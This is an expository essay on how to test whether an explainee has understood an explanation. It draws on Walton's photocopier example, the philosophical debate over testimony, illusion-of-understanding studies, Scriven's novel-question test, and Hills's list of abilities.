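# How to Test Whether an Explanation Has Been Understood

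## What it means for an explanation to transfer understanding

People who explain how a machine works, why a train is late or what a diagnosis means usually want the listener to understand. Finding out whether the listener does is a practical problem for teachers, doctors and designers of AI systems, and philosophers, argumentation theorists and psychologists have all proposed tests for it. Most of these tests give the listener questions or tasks and use the answers to judge understanding. In this field, the explainer is the person or machine that gives the explanation, the explainee is the one who receives it, and the explanandum is the thing that needs explaining.

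*A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) gives the example of two office workers, Arlene and Bob. Arlene has used the office photocopier many times, and Bob is new. Neither is an engineer. Bob already knows roughly how photocopiers work, but he needs to learn the peculiarities of this one. He asks how to make two-sided copies from one-sided originals, and Arlene tells him the steps. Arlene is the explainer, Bob is the explainee, and the explanandum is how this photocopier makes two-sided copies.

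Suppose Bob says "I see" and walks off with his papers. Arlene knows what she told him, but she can't tell from his reply what he can now do with it. He may understand how the machine handles paper, or he may have memorised button presses that work for this one job but will leave him stuck when the originals are themselves double-sided.

### Success as a transfer of understanding

Walton defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding. The explainee asks about something he does not understand and comes to understand it through the explainer's reply.

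That definition depends on several conditions. Both parties must already accept the fact being explained, and the explainer must have some understanding of it that the explainee lacks. She must also have a fair idea of how he sees the matter and what he takes for granted, which Walton calls empathy. If she is an expert and he is not, she must use words he knows. She must supply a chain of reasoning that ends in the fact being explained, and he must understand its premises and each of its steps. The last condition, which Walton calls the transfer condition, is that this reasoning leads the explainee to understand what he previously did not. Following the steps is not enough to meet it, since a student can check every line of a proof and still not understand why the theorem holds. For Walton, an explainer who meets only some of these conditions has attempted an explanation but not succeeded.

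Walton drew the theory partly from work on expert systems, programs that use a store of expert knowledge to solve problems and answer questions. When a user asked such a program why it had reached a conclusion, it often returned a "trace explanation", the sequence of inferences that led there. A trace could be accurate and still not help a non-expert, who lacked the knowledge needed to see the point of the steps. Walton thinks a "deep" explanation, in which the system works out what the user does and doesn't know and builds on that, comes closest to fulfilling the purpose of explanation.

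The same explanation can succeed with one person and fail with another. A scientist may explain a finding very well to a colleague in her own field, but the same words may be useless to a jury. So nobody can tell whether an explanation worked just by reading it.

In 2004 Walton left open how to judge whether an explanation has succeeded in a particular case, except to say that the transfer condition would matter most. In *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, Walton (2011) proposed that the two parties should switch to an examination dialogue, in which one party tests the other's understanding by asking questions.

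### Explaining and arguing

Explanations are easy to confuse with arguments, since both can consist of a chain of reasoning and use words like "therefore". An argument gives the hearer reasons to accept a claim he doubts, whereas an explanation helps him make sense of something he already accepts. Walton's example of an explanation is the statement that cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with enzymes that gradually break the grass down. Nobody doubts that cows can digest grass, so the speaker isn't trying to prove it. A rough check for any passage is whether the hearer doubts or already accepts the statement at the end of the reasoning. If he doubts it, the passage is an argument. Walton admits that this check fails on many real texts, where the context leaves it unclear what the hearer accepts.

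In *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, Arioua formally extends Walton's system and keeps the requirement that the explainer and the explainee agree from the outset that the statement under discussion is true.

Someone who argues for a claim succeeds when the hearer sincerely accepts it. An explainer can't test for success the same way, because the hearer may already accept the fact being explained. Bob never doubted that the photocopier could make two-sided copies, so Arlene can't tell from his acceptance of that fact whether she has helped him.

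People can agree on a fact and still differ about what needs explaining. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen: "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why he, rather than somebody else, ate it. If the stress is on "apple", the question is why he chose that over other food, and if it is on "eat", why he didn't do something else with the apple. An explainee who gets a good answer to the wrong question may believe all of it and still lack the explanation he asked for.

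### Knowing that, and understanding why

A person can know that one thing happened because of another and still not understand why it happened. The standard example is Duncan Pritchard's, quoted in *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2015). A house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and the owner's young son asks his father why. The father knows the cause and tells him, and the boy trusts his father, so by ordinary standards the boy now knows it too. He can repeat the explanation to anyone who asks, but he has no conception of how faulty wiring might start a fire.

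Philosophers usually say that the boy doesn't "grasp" the connection between the wiring and the fire, but "grasp" is a metaphor that needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and others explain it by what a person with the grasp can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate which changes in one part will alter the others. The boy can't do either of these things with wiring.

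Pritchard and others use this example to show that knowing why and understanding why are different states. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett doubts that ordinary speech supports them. He thinks someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say that he doesn't really *know* why the house burned down, or that he does *understand* why (the wiring) but doesn't get how the fire started. Hazlett may well be right about how people use the words, but the boy has the same information and the same gap under either description, and a test has to detect that gap.

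Understanding why something happened also seems to require a true explanation. If the father had blamed an arsonist, his son might have reasoned well about matches and motives, but he still would not have understood why the house burned down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports that most authors accept this requirement for understanding why something happened, but disagree more about whether it applies to understanding a whole subject. Elgin gives the example of a second-grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes. Strictly speaking, that is false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But understanding a subject comes in degrees, and the child surely has some grasp of evolution.

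### Can one person give another understanding?

Walton's word "transfer" suggests that Arlene had something and passed it to Bob. Many philosophers deny that understanding can be passed on in this way. Their debate is about testimony, the philosophical term for learning something from another person's say-so. Both sides agree that testimony spreads knowledge. For example, when someone says that the next train leaves at 4:15, her listener then knows it too. They disagree about whether testimony can spread understanding in the same sense. Hazlett calls those who think it can "optimists" and those who think it can't "pessimists".

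One reason for pessimism is that the explainee has to see the connection for himself. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, traces this thought to scholars of Plato, above all Myles Burnyeat. A schoolboy may learn from his teacher that certain propositions prove a theorem. He may believe this on excellent authority, and so know it, without seeing how the propositions prove the theorem. Grimm, who goes on to criticise the view, illustrates it with a dinner guest who asks for a corkscrew and is handed a fistful of levers and screws. The guest still has to assemble the corkscrew, and he may not manage it. For the pessimist, an explanation always leaves the explainee with this kind of work to do.

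The other main reason is that understanding is an ability, or know-how. Alison Hills, in work that Grimm discusses, says that someone who understands why something is so can draw conclusions about a new case. If you understand that a window shattered because a heavy brick hit it, you can infer that a drop of rain would not have broken it. Hills argues that abilities rarely pass from one person to another by words alone; hardly anyone, for example, learns to swim from a textbook.

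Optimists have answers to both. Hazlett replies to the first that nobody can believe something for you either, yet knowledge still spreads by testimony. Grimm adds that pessimists pick hard examples, such as quantum mechanics, and overlook easy ones. Someone who asks "Why are you late?" and is told "Traffic" understands with almost no effort. Boyd makes a similar point but adds that what counts as easy depends on a person's background, so one sentence can be enough for an expert where a layperson would need a course. Greco (2018) goes further in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*. He takes understanding to be systematic knowledge of what depends on what, and he sees no reason in principle why a series of history lectures couldn't pass that on.

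In Grimm's longest example, an intercom announcement on a platform at Paddington Station in London said that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross, and that travellers should go up one flight of stairs and exit to the left, where a bus was waiting. Grimm says that he and everyone else on the platform now understood why the train was late and knew how to reach King's Cross. His evidence is that they all went up the stairs and turned left. This is decent evidence that they understood the directions, but no evidence that they understood the reason for the delay, since a traveller who had missed the first half of the announcement would have done the same.

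Hazlett argues, against the pessimists, that the abilities that come with understanding are a consequence of it and not part of it. Someone who understands why the climate is changing can say what would happen under a different policy because she understands. He also argues that some abilities can be acquired without practice. The cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a piece of meat is by pressing the muscle at the base of the thumb. With the index finger touching the thumb, the muscle feels like rare meat, and it gets firmer as the other fingers are added. A listener can use this method correctly the first time.

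Even if the pessimists are right, an explainer can cause understanding without handing it over, and pessimists mostly agree. Linda Zagzebski, whom Boyd quotes as a leading pessimist, allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will then acquire it. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes two methods of teaching, "transmission", which leaves the learner with second-hand knowledge, and "propagation", which leaves him with first-hand knowledge. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, reject the pessimist view, but they too describe it as allowing that a speaker can facilitate understanding, though the achievement remains the hearer's.

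"Transfer of understanding" in Walton's definition is best read as requiring only that the explainee comes to understand the explanandum because of what the explainer said. Bob's understanding can be entirely his own work and still exist because of what Arlene said.

### What this implies for a test

If the pessimists are right, even a complete and accurate recording of Arlene's explanation would not show her whether Bob had put the parts together. She would have to give Bob a task that requires him to connect the parts, such as working out how to copy a two-sided original. Having him repeat her words would not be enough, because the boy in the burned house could repeat his father's. Michael Scriven's test applies the same idea to explanations in general, using questions that cannot be answered by recall.

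Optimists might say that easy cases need no test, and in practice they are right. A speaker who answers "traffic" can skip the test, but only because she already knows that her colleague knows what traffic does to journeys. "Faulty wiring" is an answer of the same form, and it failed with the boy because he lacked the equivalent knowledge about wires. Whether telling is enough depends on the explainee, so even optimists should look at what he can do.

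The two sides differ over what a good performance shows. For Hills, Bob exercises the understanding itself when he copes with the two-sided original. For Hazlett, he displays one of its effects, which can mislead, since a nervous person who understands may fumble and someone who doesn't may press the right button by luck. The difference matters little in practice, because on Hills's account too, people can fail at things they are able to do, and one success might be luck.

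Hazlett thinks that someone who gains understanding from another person's explanation is entitled to refer questions about its ultimate grounds back to that person. If so, Bob can understand the machine from Arlene's explanation and still say "ask Arlene" when a colleague wants proof that it works that way. A tester should then ask him what follows from the explanation, and should not mark him down for being unable to defend it independently.

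Finally, "because of what the explainer said" is a causal claim, and a good performance alone doesn't establish it. If Bob used the same model of photocopier in his last job and had forgotten that he knew it, he might pass any test Arlene could devise even though her explanation taught him nothing. To show that her explanation transferred understanding, Arlene also needs some idea of what he could do before she gave it.

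## Why agreement does not show understanding

Arlene wants Bob to understand how the photocopier makes two-sided copies. When he says "I see", he may mean that he believes what she told him or that he feels he has understood it, or he may just want to get back to his desk. Acceptance is taking an explanation to be true or good enough, or saying that one does. Felt understanding is the explainee's sense of having understood. Neither is proof of understanding, because people often accept an explanation, or feel they have understood it, without understanding it.

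### How the three states come apart

A historian of chemistry can understand the phlogiston theory and still be sure that phlogiston doesn't exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that a burning object gives off a substance called phlogiston. On this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston. The historian can work out what these chemists would have expected to happen with a bigger jar or a second candle.

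She understands the theory, but it doesn't help her understand burning, since understanding why something happens seems to require a true explanation. A person can also understand a true explanation without accepting it. A student who rejects evolution on religious grounds may still learn natural selection well enough to predict what a course of antibiotics will do to a population of bacteria.

A person can also accept an explanation without understanding it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that his cramps come from lactose intolerance, which means that his gut makes too little of the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. The patient trusts her and believes all of it. But in the supermarket, he can't work out whether the diagnosis has anything to do with butter, or with a packet soup that contains milk powder. He may be aware of this, in which case he accepts the explanation without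 even feeling that he understands it.

People can also feel that they understand a theory without understanding or accepting it. A man might say he knows perfectly well what Darwin claimed, and that it is nonsense because no ape has ever given birth to a human being. Conversely, a student might solve every problem on an exam and leave convinced that she never understood the subject.

### Answers to "Do you understand?"

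Teachers who want to know whether a student has understood often ask. In *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995) studied what students reply. They analysed transcripts of 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods, and 22 in which high school students tutored seventh-graders who had trouble with algebra. None of the 13 tutors had special training in tutoring.

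A tutor's question usually started a five-step routine. The tutor asked, the student answered, the tutor gave brief feedback, the two improved the answer together, and the tutor checked whether the student had understood. In one exchange, a tutor asked what a factorial design was, and the student said that it has two variables. The tutor said "Uh-huh" and began a fuller definition, pausing near the end so that the student could supply the words "dependent variable". The tutor then asked, "Do you see that?" and the student said "Uh-huh". The definition had improved, but most of it was the tutor's. The tutors typically supplied more of the information in the answers than the students did, even though the tutors had asked the questions.

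In 92% of cases, the tutor's final check was only "Do you understand?" or "Okay?". In 7%, the tutor asked a simple follow-up question. Tutors hardly ever asked a complex question or set a new problem.

Graesser and colleagues compared the undergraduates' replies with their course results. Students who finished with an A answered "yes" 46% of the time, compared with 62% for B students, 61% for C students and 52% for those with a C-minus or a D. The weakest students were slightly more likely to say "yes" than the strongest. Students who answered "no" more often tended to have higher exam scores, and the paper cites a study of physics students by Michelene Chi and others that found the same.

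These figures don't show that any particular "yes" was false. A course grade measures what a student knows about the whole subject, and a strong student who says "no" may be right that she didn't understand the last point. Only five students got an A, so the percentages could easily have come out differently. But a tutor learns almost nothing from a "yes" about whether the student knows the subject.

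In one of the transcripts, a tutor asked whether a student had any trouble with a certain kind of word problem. The student said not really, and repeated this when the tutor pressed him. The tutor then asked him to write the equation for one of these problems, in which Dan earns 56 dollars, twice what Jim earns. The student replied that he couldn't write the equations.

The student may have believed he understood. Tutors openly acknowledged a student's error only 24% of the time, and often they just gave the right answer without pointing out the mistake and moved on. A student corrected this way has little reason to suspect that he couldn't have reached the answer himself.

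The students' answers were a better guide. The share of a student's answers that were completely correct had a correlation of 0.32 with exam scores and 0.43 with final grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The share that were wrong, vague or missing was somewhat more strongly correlated with both, at −0.52 and −0.49. These correlations are modest, and even one of about 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in exam scores unexplained. A single answer in a conversation is also weak evidence of understanding, though it is better evidence than a "yes".

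### How far people overrate their own understanding

Some of those students may have said "yes" out of embarrassment or politeness. But people also overrate their own understanding on researchers' rating scales, where they have less reason to be polite.

The best-known experiments are by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. They wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, showing how each step causes the next. They then tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding of the items again.

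The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the "illusion of explanatory depth". Participants had claimed only a fair understanding, but most lacked even that. In Cook's interview *You Do Not Think Alone*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman says that the first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale, and that people then failed miserably at explaining.

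General overconfidence doesn't fully explain this, because people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. One plausible reason is that people can check whether they know a capital by trying to name it, but few ever try to explain how a zipper works and discover that they can't.

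*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers another reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. The question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which buttons to press. Similarly, if Bob can make the copies he needs, he may sincerely say that he understands the photocopier, even though he only knows how to operate it. An explainer who asks him to rate his understanding should at least say which kind she means.

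Later work has also found the illusion. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in children from kindergarten to fourth grade. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Giving people a sense of power made them more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, which the researchers had expected it to make worse.

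When a person lowers his rating after trying to explain the zipper, he may be responding to a general loss of confidence as well as to a gap he found in his knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. The second rating is probably nearer the truth than the first, but it is still a report of a feeling and can't replace looking at what the person wrote.

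An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, compared people's claims with their answers more directly. Over 70% of respondents first said they could explain climate change. When they were then given three definitions and three explanations and asked which of each was most widely accepted among scientists, 41% identified the right ones. For poverty, over 60% had said they could explain it and 47% chose correctly, and for healthy nutrition the gap was smaller still. The percentages who chose correctly probably overstate understanding, since someone who guesses among three options is right a third of the time, and recognising an explanation is easier than producing one.

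In most of this research, people rate beliefs they held before the study. An explainee, however, has just heard an explanation, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* says that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. A person who sees what happens in a demonstration may assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it.

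People may feel that they understand something even without an explanation. In the four experiments of *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, participants read about unfamiliar natural phenomena but not about how they worked. They rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon than when told that scientists did not. The effect disappeared when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret. It seems that people credit themselves with knowledge they could get from someone else. Bob may feel that he understands the photocopier partly because Arlene does and he can always ask her. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make other people's knowledge easier to reach.

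Whether a self-rating is too high also depends on the standard. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, asks whether scientists in general suffer from illusions of understanding, since every scientific explanation leaves something out. He argues that incompleteness is unavoidable and that scientists can cope with it by treating their explanations as provisional. To find out where their understanding is illusory, he recommends formal models and preregistration (recording hypotheses and methods before collecting data). Both make scientists specify details they could skip in a loose verbal account, much as people who thought they understood zippers had to when they wrote out the steps.

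### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

The feeling of understanding probably depends to some extent on the quality of the explanation, but it depends on other things too.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with an explanation. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Good explanations gave a reason, for example that people have trouble setting aside what they know when they imagine what others know. Bad explanations only restated the finding. Half the explanations of each kind also included a remark about brain scans or brain areas that added nothing to the logic. Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation.

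*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* reports that the first group was 81 people without training in the field. They found the circular explanations more satisfying with the brain talk than without it. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, reports that the addition did not change how satisfying this group found the good explanations, and that students in an introductory neuroscience class showed the effect too.

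Later results are mixed. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, said that attempts to replicate the finding had largely failed. In their own two experiments, people who read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study thought the study was sound when its result agreed with their existing beliefs, and thought poorly of it when the result went against them. But *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up by Weisberg and two other colleagues, found the effect again, and the courtroom review adds that neither the length of the explanation nor its jargon accounted for it. This effect is separate from any effect of brain pictures, which Weisberg and her colleagues didn't use in 2008. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* finds little evidence that such pictures are especially persuasive.

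*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features from earlier research that have a similar effect. People prefer explanations that are longer, mention more causes, or give the phenomenon a name, even when the name adds no information. They also like explanations that appeal to a purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none.

None of these studies tested whether readers understood the phenomena, so they don't show directly that the brain talk left anyone's understanding unchanged. But the circular explanations gave no reason for the phenomenon, so they contained very little to understand, and adding a remark about frontal lobes didn't supply a reason. An explainer who relied on such ratings could raise her score by padding her explanations, and the same problem arises when users rate the explanations that machines give of their own outputs. Scurich and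 Shniderman's results also suggest that a rating of an explanation's quality may partly reflect whether the reader wanted the conclusion to be true.

### Feeling that one has learned

In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared how much undergraduates felt they had learned with how they scored on a test. The students had either a conventional lecture or "active" instruction, in which they worked on problems during class. Those in the active classes scored higher but felt that they had learned less.

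A likely reason is that they found the active classes hard work. *Can active learning techniques simultaneously develop students' hard and soft skills?* describes the same pattern, in which students got better results but felt they had learned less, and reports that they took their mental effort as a sign that they were learning badly. A fluent lecture has the opposite effect because it gives listeners few chances to get stuck and notice what they don't understand.

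*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in a survey of students. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. This is only an association, and the two kinds of class may have differed in other ways.

Medical students reacted differently. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that they felt they learned more from active sessions. This was a randomized trial in which the same students had both kinds of session. The paper suggests that older students who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning, or that the difference came from the material. Its measure of perceived learning also included how much students enjoyed the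 session and how effective they found the instructor, so it may have reflected liking as much as a sense of learning.

A tester could not correct for the feeling of understanding in both groups by subtracting a fixed amount. Among the undergraduates, the feeling was lower where test scores were higher, whereas among the medical students it was higher with active teaching.

### Trout's argument, and what the feeling is good for

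The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. People tend to accept an explanation because it gives them this sense, but Trout says the sense comes partly from two biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, after learning how something turned out, that one could have predicted it. Both biases affect how people judge false explanations as well as true ones. Chemists who believed in phlogiston presumably felt that they understood burning. For Trout, a good explanation is an accurate one, and people can't tell whether an explanation is accurate from the feeling that they understand it.

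Walton, citing Trout, warns that confidence in having understood can be highly misleading. Partly for this reason, his theory ties understanding to the ability of one party in a dialogue to fill gaps in the other's reasoning, rather than to a psychological state of conviction. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue that scientists too may overestimate how deeply they understand what they study.

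Trout's argument is about whether the explanation is true, but someone testing understanding mostly wants to know whether the explainee understands it. The feeling of understanding could be useless for judging truth and still be of some use for judging understanding. The historian who feels that she understands the phlogiston theory is right that she does, even though the theory is false. So Trout's argument alone doesn't settle how much weight Arlene should give to Bob's "I see".

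His critics can also say that a feeling can be useful without being proof, because it can motivate people. A person who feels lost asks another question or rereads the page, and the pleasure of finally understanding something helps keep people working at hard subjects. The weakness of this defence is that the feeling also makes people stop when it comes too early, since someone who feels sure that he understands zippers has no reason to take one apart.

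Some evidence suggests that the feeling may also be a fallible sign. In *How causal information affects decisions*, people answered questions about managing diabetes and weight, then said how confident they were. On the diabetes question, the odds of a correct answer were nearly six times as high among the "very" confident as among the "somewhat" confident. On the weight question, they were between two and three times as high, but this difference was not statistically significant. In *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission*, however, people who knew more rated themselves lower when asked how knowledgeable they were about the way a virus works.

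The first study asked people about an answer they had just given, and the second asked about a whole subject. People are plausibly better at judging the answer, because they have just produced it. The drop in Rozenblit and Keil's ratings fits this, since it came after people had tried to explain. If this is right, the explainee's feeling of understanding is most reliable after he has tried to use what he heard, and least reliable straight after the explanation, when explainers usually ask about it.

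Some philosophers think experience plays a deeper role in understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, give the example of someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. If he then sees the two to scale, as a bowling ball and a peppercorn, he seems to understand the difference better than he did before. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, instead define understanding by what someone can do, and hold that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. But the experience in the bowling-ball example is picturing the sizes, and a person can feel sure he has understood without picturing anything. So even if understanding requires an experience, a confident "yes" doesn't prove that someone has understood.

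An explainer can still use the answers she gets if she treats "no" and "yes" differently. In the tutoring sessions, the better students said "no" more often, presumably because they noticed real gaps, so after a "no" it is worth asking what exactly is unclear. A "yes" means only that the explainee has no more questions for now and that the explainer can start asking her own.

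## Scriven's test: questions that recall cannot answer

If Arlene asks Bob which button she told him to press first, he can answer from memory, and she learns only that he was listening. In *The Concept of Comprehension* (1972), the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed testing whether people understand a theory by asking them questions about it that they can't answer just by repeating what they've been told.

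Two of Scriven's other papers help explain what such questions might detect. *Explanations, Predictions, and Laws* (1962) treats understanding as, roughly, organised knowledge, so a person who understands a subject knows its facts and how they are related. *The Limits of Explication* (2002) describes explaining as filling gaps in someone's understanding, which is possible only if they already understand something. A listener who remembers a new fact without relating it to anything else he knows still has the gap.

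Someone can answer a recall question by repeating what the explanation said. The answer to a new question is not stated in the explanation, but someone who understood the explanation could work it out.

### Two questions about a cow

Suppose a farmer gives a visitor Walton's explanation that cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with enzymes that gradually break the grass down. If the farmer then asks what breaks the grass down, the visitor can answer "enzymes" without knowing what an enzyme is, because the question only tests recall. People can even answer recall questions about nonsense. Anyone who hears that the dorf plimmed because its trindle was bent can say why it plimmed.

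Next she asks what would happen if an illness made food pass through a cow's gut in half the usual time. Her explanation didn't mention illness or speed, so the visitor can't answer by repeating it. If he saw why the length of the gut matters, he can work out that the enzymes would have less of the time they need, and that the cow would get less out of the same grass. If he only memorised the sentence, he might still guess correctly, since "less" is one of only a few possible answers, so she should also ask him why.

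A new question is fair if the visitor can answer it from the explanation and what he already knows. Some questions require more than that. The farmer might ask what would happen if a drug killed the microbes in the cow's stomach. The cow would suffer, because microbes make the enzymes that break down the toughest parts of the grass. But the farmer never mentioned microbes, so a visitor who can't answer may still have understood everything she said.

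Rewording a question doesn't make it new. The visitor can answer "Which substances are responsible for breaking down plant matter in cattle?" just by matching a few synonyms. A question also stops being new once he hears the answer. If the farmer tells him what the illness would do and asks again next week, he can answer from memory.

*An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* suggests why new questions separate understanding from memory. It argues that people understand a phenomenon by making inferences about the explanations they receive, which they do by building mental models with the right causal and logical properties. On this view, the visitor has something like a working picture of grass moving slowly past enzymes, and he can speed it up to see what changes. Walton similarly says that understanding uses the familiar to fill gaps in an unfamiliar situation. He also cites the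 philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who repeatedly stressed that copying someone else's thoughts doesn't yield understanding.

When an explanation is false, as the phlogiston theory was, a correct inference from it shows only that someone understands the theory. A tester therefore has to make clear whether she is asking what the theory implies or what really happens.

### What if things had been different?

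Scriven's criterion excludes recall questions, but it doesn't identify which new questions are worth asking. The philosopher of science James Woodward offers one answer in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that a causal explanation should let people answer "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would have changed if the factors it mentions had been different. Woodward meant this as an account of what makes something an explanation, but it also suggests testing whether the explainee can use the explanation to answer such questions, including the farmer's question about the illness.

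Woodward counts only differences made by an intervention, which is an outside change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. The usual illustration is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm. Someone who knows only that the two go together can predict storms quite well. But to say whether pushing the needle back up would prevent the storm, he has to know that falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

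But the simplest questions of this kind are poor tests, since the word "because" in the explanation already implies the answer. A reader can guess that the dorf probably would not have plimmed if its trindle had been straight, without knowing what a dorf is. Likewise, the boy whose house burned down could say that it would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. A better question is whether the wiring could have started the fire if an electrician had cut off all power to the house that morning. To answer that, the boy needs some idea of what electricity does in a faulty wire. So a tester should change something other than whether the named cause was present.

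Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, base their example questions on a real diagnosis. A 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy came to an emergency department with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. She was diagnosed with an autoimmune hemolytic anemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, and a respiratory infection. In some questions, they add a fact that wasn't true of her, for example by asking whether the diagnosis would be different if she had been a drug addict long ago. In others, they change a fact that was true, for example by making her a man or 62 years old, or by removing the fever. They also ask whether her symptoms would have been different if she had had acute leukemia.

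Bodlović and colleagues argue that questions about invented facts do little to help a doctor diagnose the woman in front of her. A doctor who goes wrong when the real facts change, however, may not know how to weigh the evidence she has. That seems right about diagnosis, but a tester can use invented facts too, because someone who understands an explanation should have some idea of what makes no difference. The question about leukemia is probably the most revealing. Leukemia could also have caused the dark urine, fever and cough, so the doctor has to know which findings counted against it. One was that the woman's blood contained no blasts, which are immature blood cells.

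A "what if" question doesn't have to call for a prediction. Scriven argued in much of his early work that people can explain an event they could not have predicted. His best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. A patient's syphilis explains his paresis, but nobody could have predicted that he would develop it. So we can fairly ask someone who has heard this explanation whether early treatment would have spared him, but not whether another patient with syphilis will develop paresis.

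Woodward's questions also suit some explanations better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that in ordinary English people also explain what a word means or how to bake a pie, but the philosophical models it discusses are meant for explanations of why things happen. Arlene's explanation is more like explaining how to bake a pie, because she told Bob how to do something, so her new question can be a job he hasn't done before.

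### Hills's list of abilities

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complained that philosophers usually leave the meaning of "grasping" to the imagination. Alison Hills is more definite. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she says that grasping why something is so means having the link between the reason and the result under one's "cognitive control", and she lists the abilities this involves. Applied to her example of a window that shattered because a brick hit it, they are roughly these:

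- following someone else's explanation of why the window broke
- explaining in one's own words why it broke
- concluding, from the fact that the brick hit it, that it broke or probably broke
- drawing the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a cricket ball or a raindrop
- giving the brick as the reason when told that the window broke
- giving the right reason in a similar case, such as a cracked greenhouse pane

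The two abilities that involve similar cases are the most useful to a tester, because they call for new questions in Scriven's sense. By contrast, someone who has memorised the explanation can link the brick to the broken window in either direction, because the explanation already did so. Explaining in one's own words is harder, but a fluent speaker can get some way by swapping synonyms. Following an explanation happens silently, so the tester needs some other sign of it.

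These two abilities also run in opposite directions. A tester can give Bob a cause and ask for the effect, such as what the machine will do with a stack of double-sided originals. Or she can give him an effect and ask for the cause, for example by showing him copies with every second page missing and asking what the person at the machine probably did wrong. He may be able to do one and not the other. Most "what if" questions go from cause to effect, so Hills's list is a useful reminder to ask the other kind too.

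Hills's account also covers reasons that are not causes. Bodlović and colleagues report her example of a moral explanation that appeals to the suffering of animals under modern farming. To have that explanation under control, a person must also reason correctly about animals that don't suffer or don't live on farms, such as wild animals and fish. A tester can check this without intervening on anything, by finding a case where the reason no longer applies and seeing whether the explainee notices.

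### Passing from memory

Someone could pass any of these tests by memorising a table of answers. Suppose somebody who understands photocopiers writes down every question Arlene might ask and its correct answer, and Bob learns the list by heart. He would answer every question correctly without understanding anything about the machine.

The philosopher Ned Block used the same idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine only looks up what to say next, so Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are, a point that applies equally to understanding.

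In practice, such a table soon gets too long for a person to learn. The office machine might take one-sided or two-sided originals and make one-sided or two-sided copies, on four sizes of paper from any of three trays, in colour or black and white, with or without a staple. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 192 different jobs. Bob is very unlikely to have memorised 192 procedures during a short conversation, but a few principles about how the machine handles paper would let him work out any of them. If Arlene picks a few jobs without warning and he manages them all, he is far more likely to have understood the explanation than to have memorised the table.

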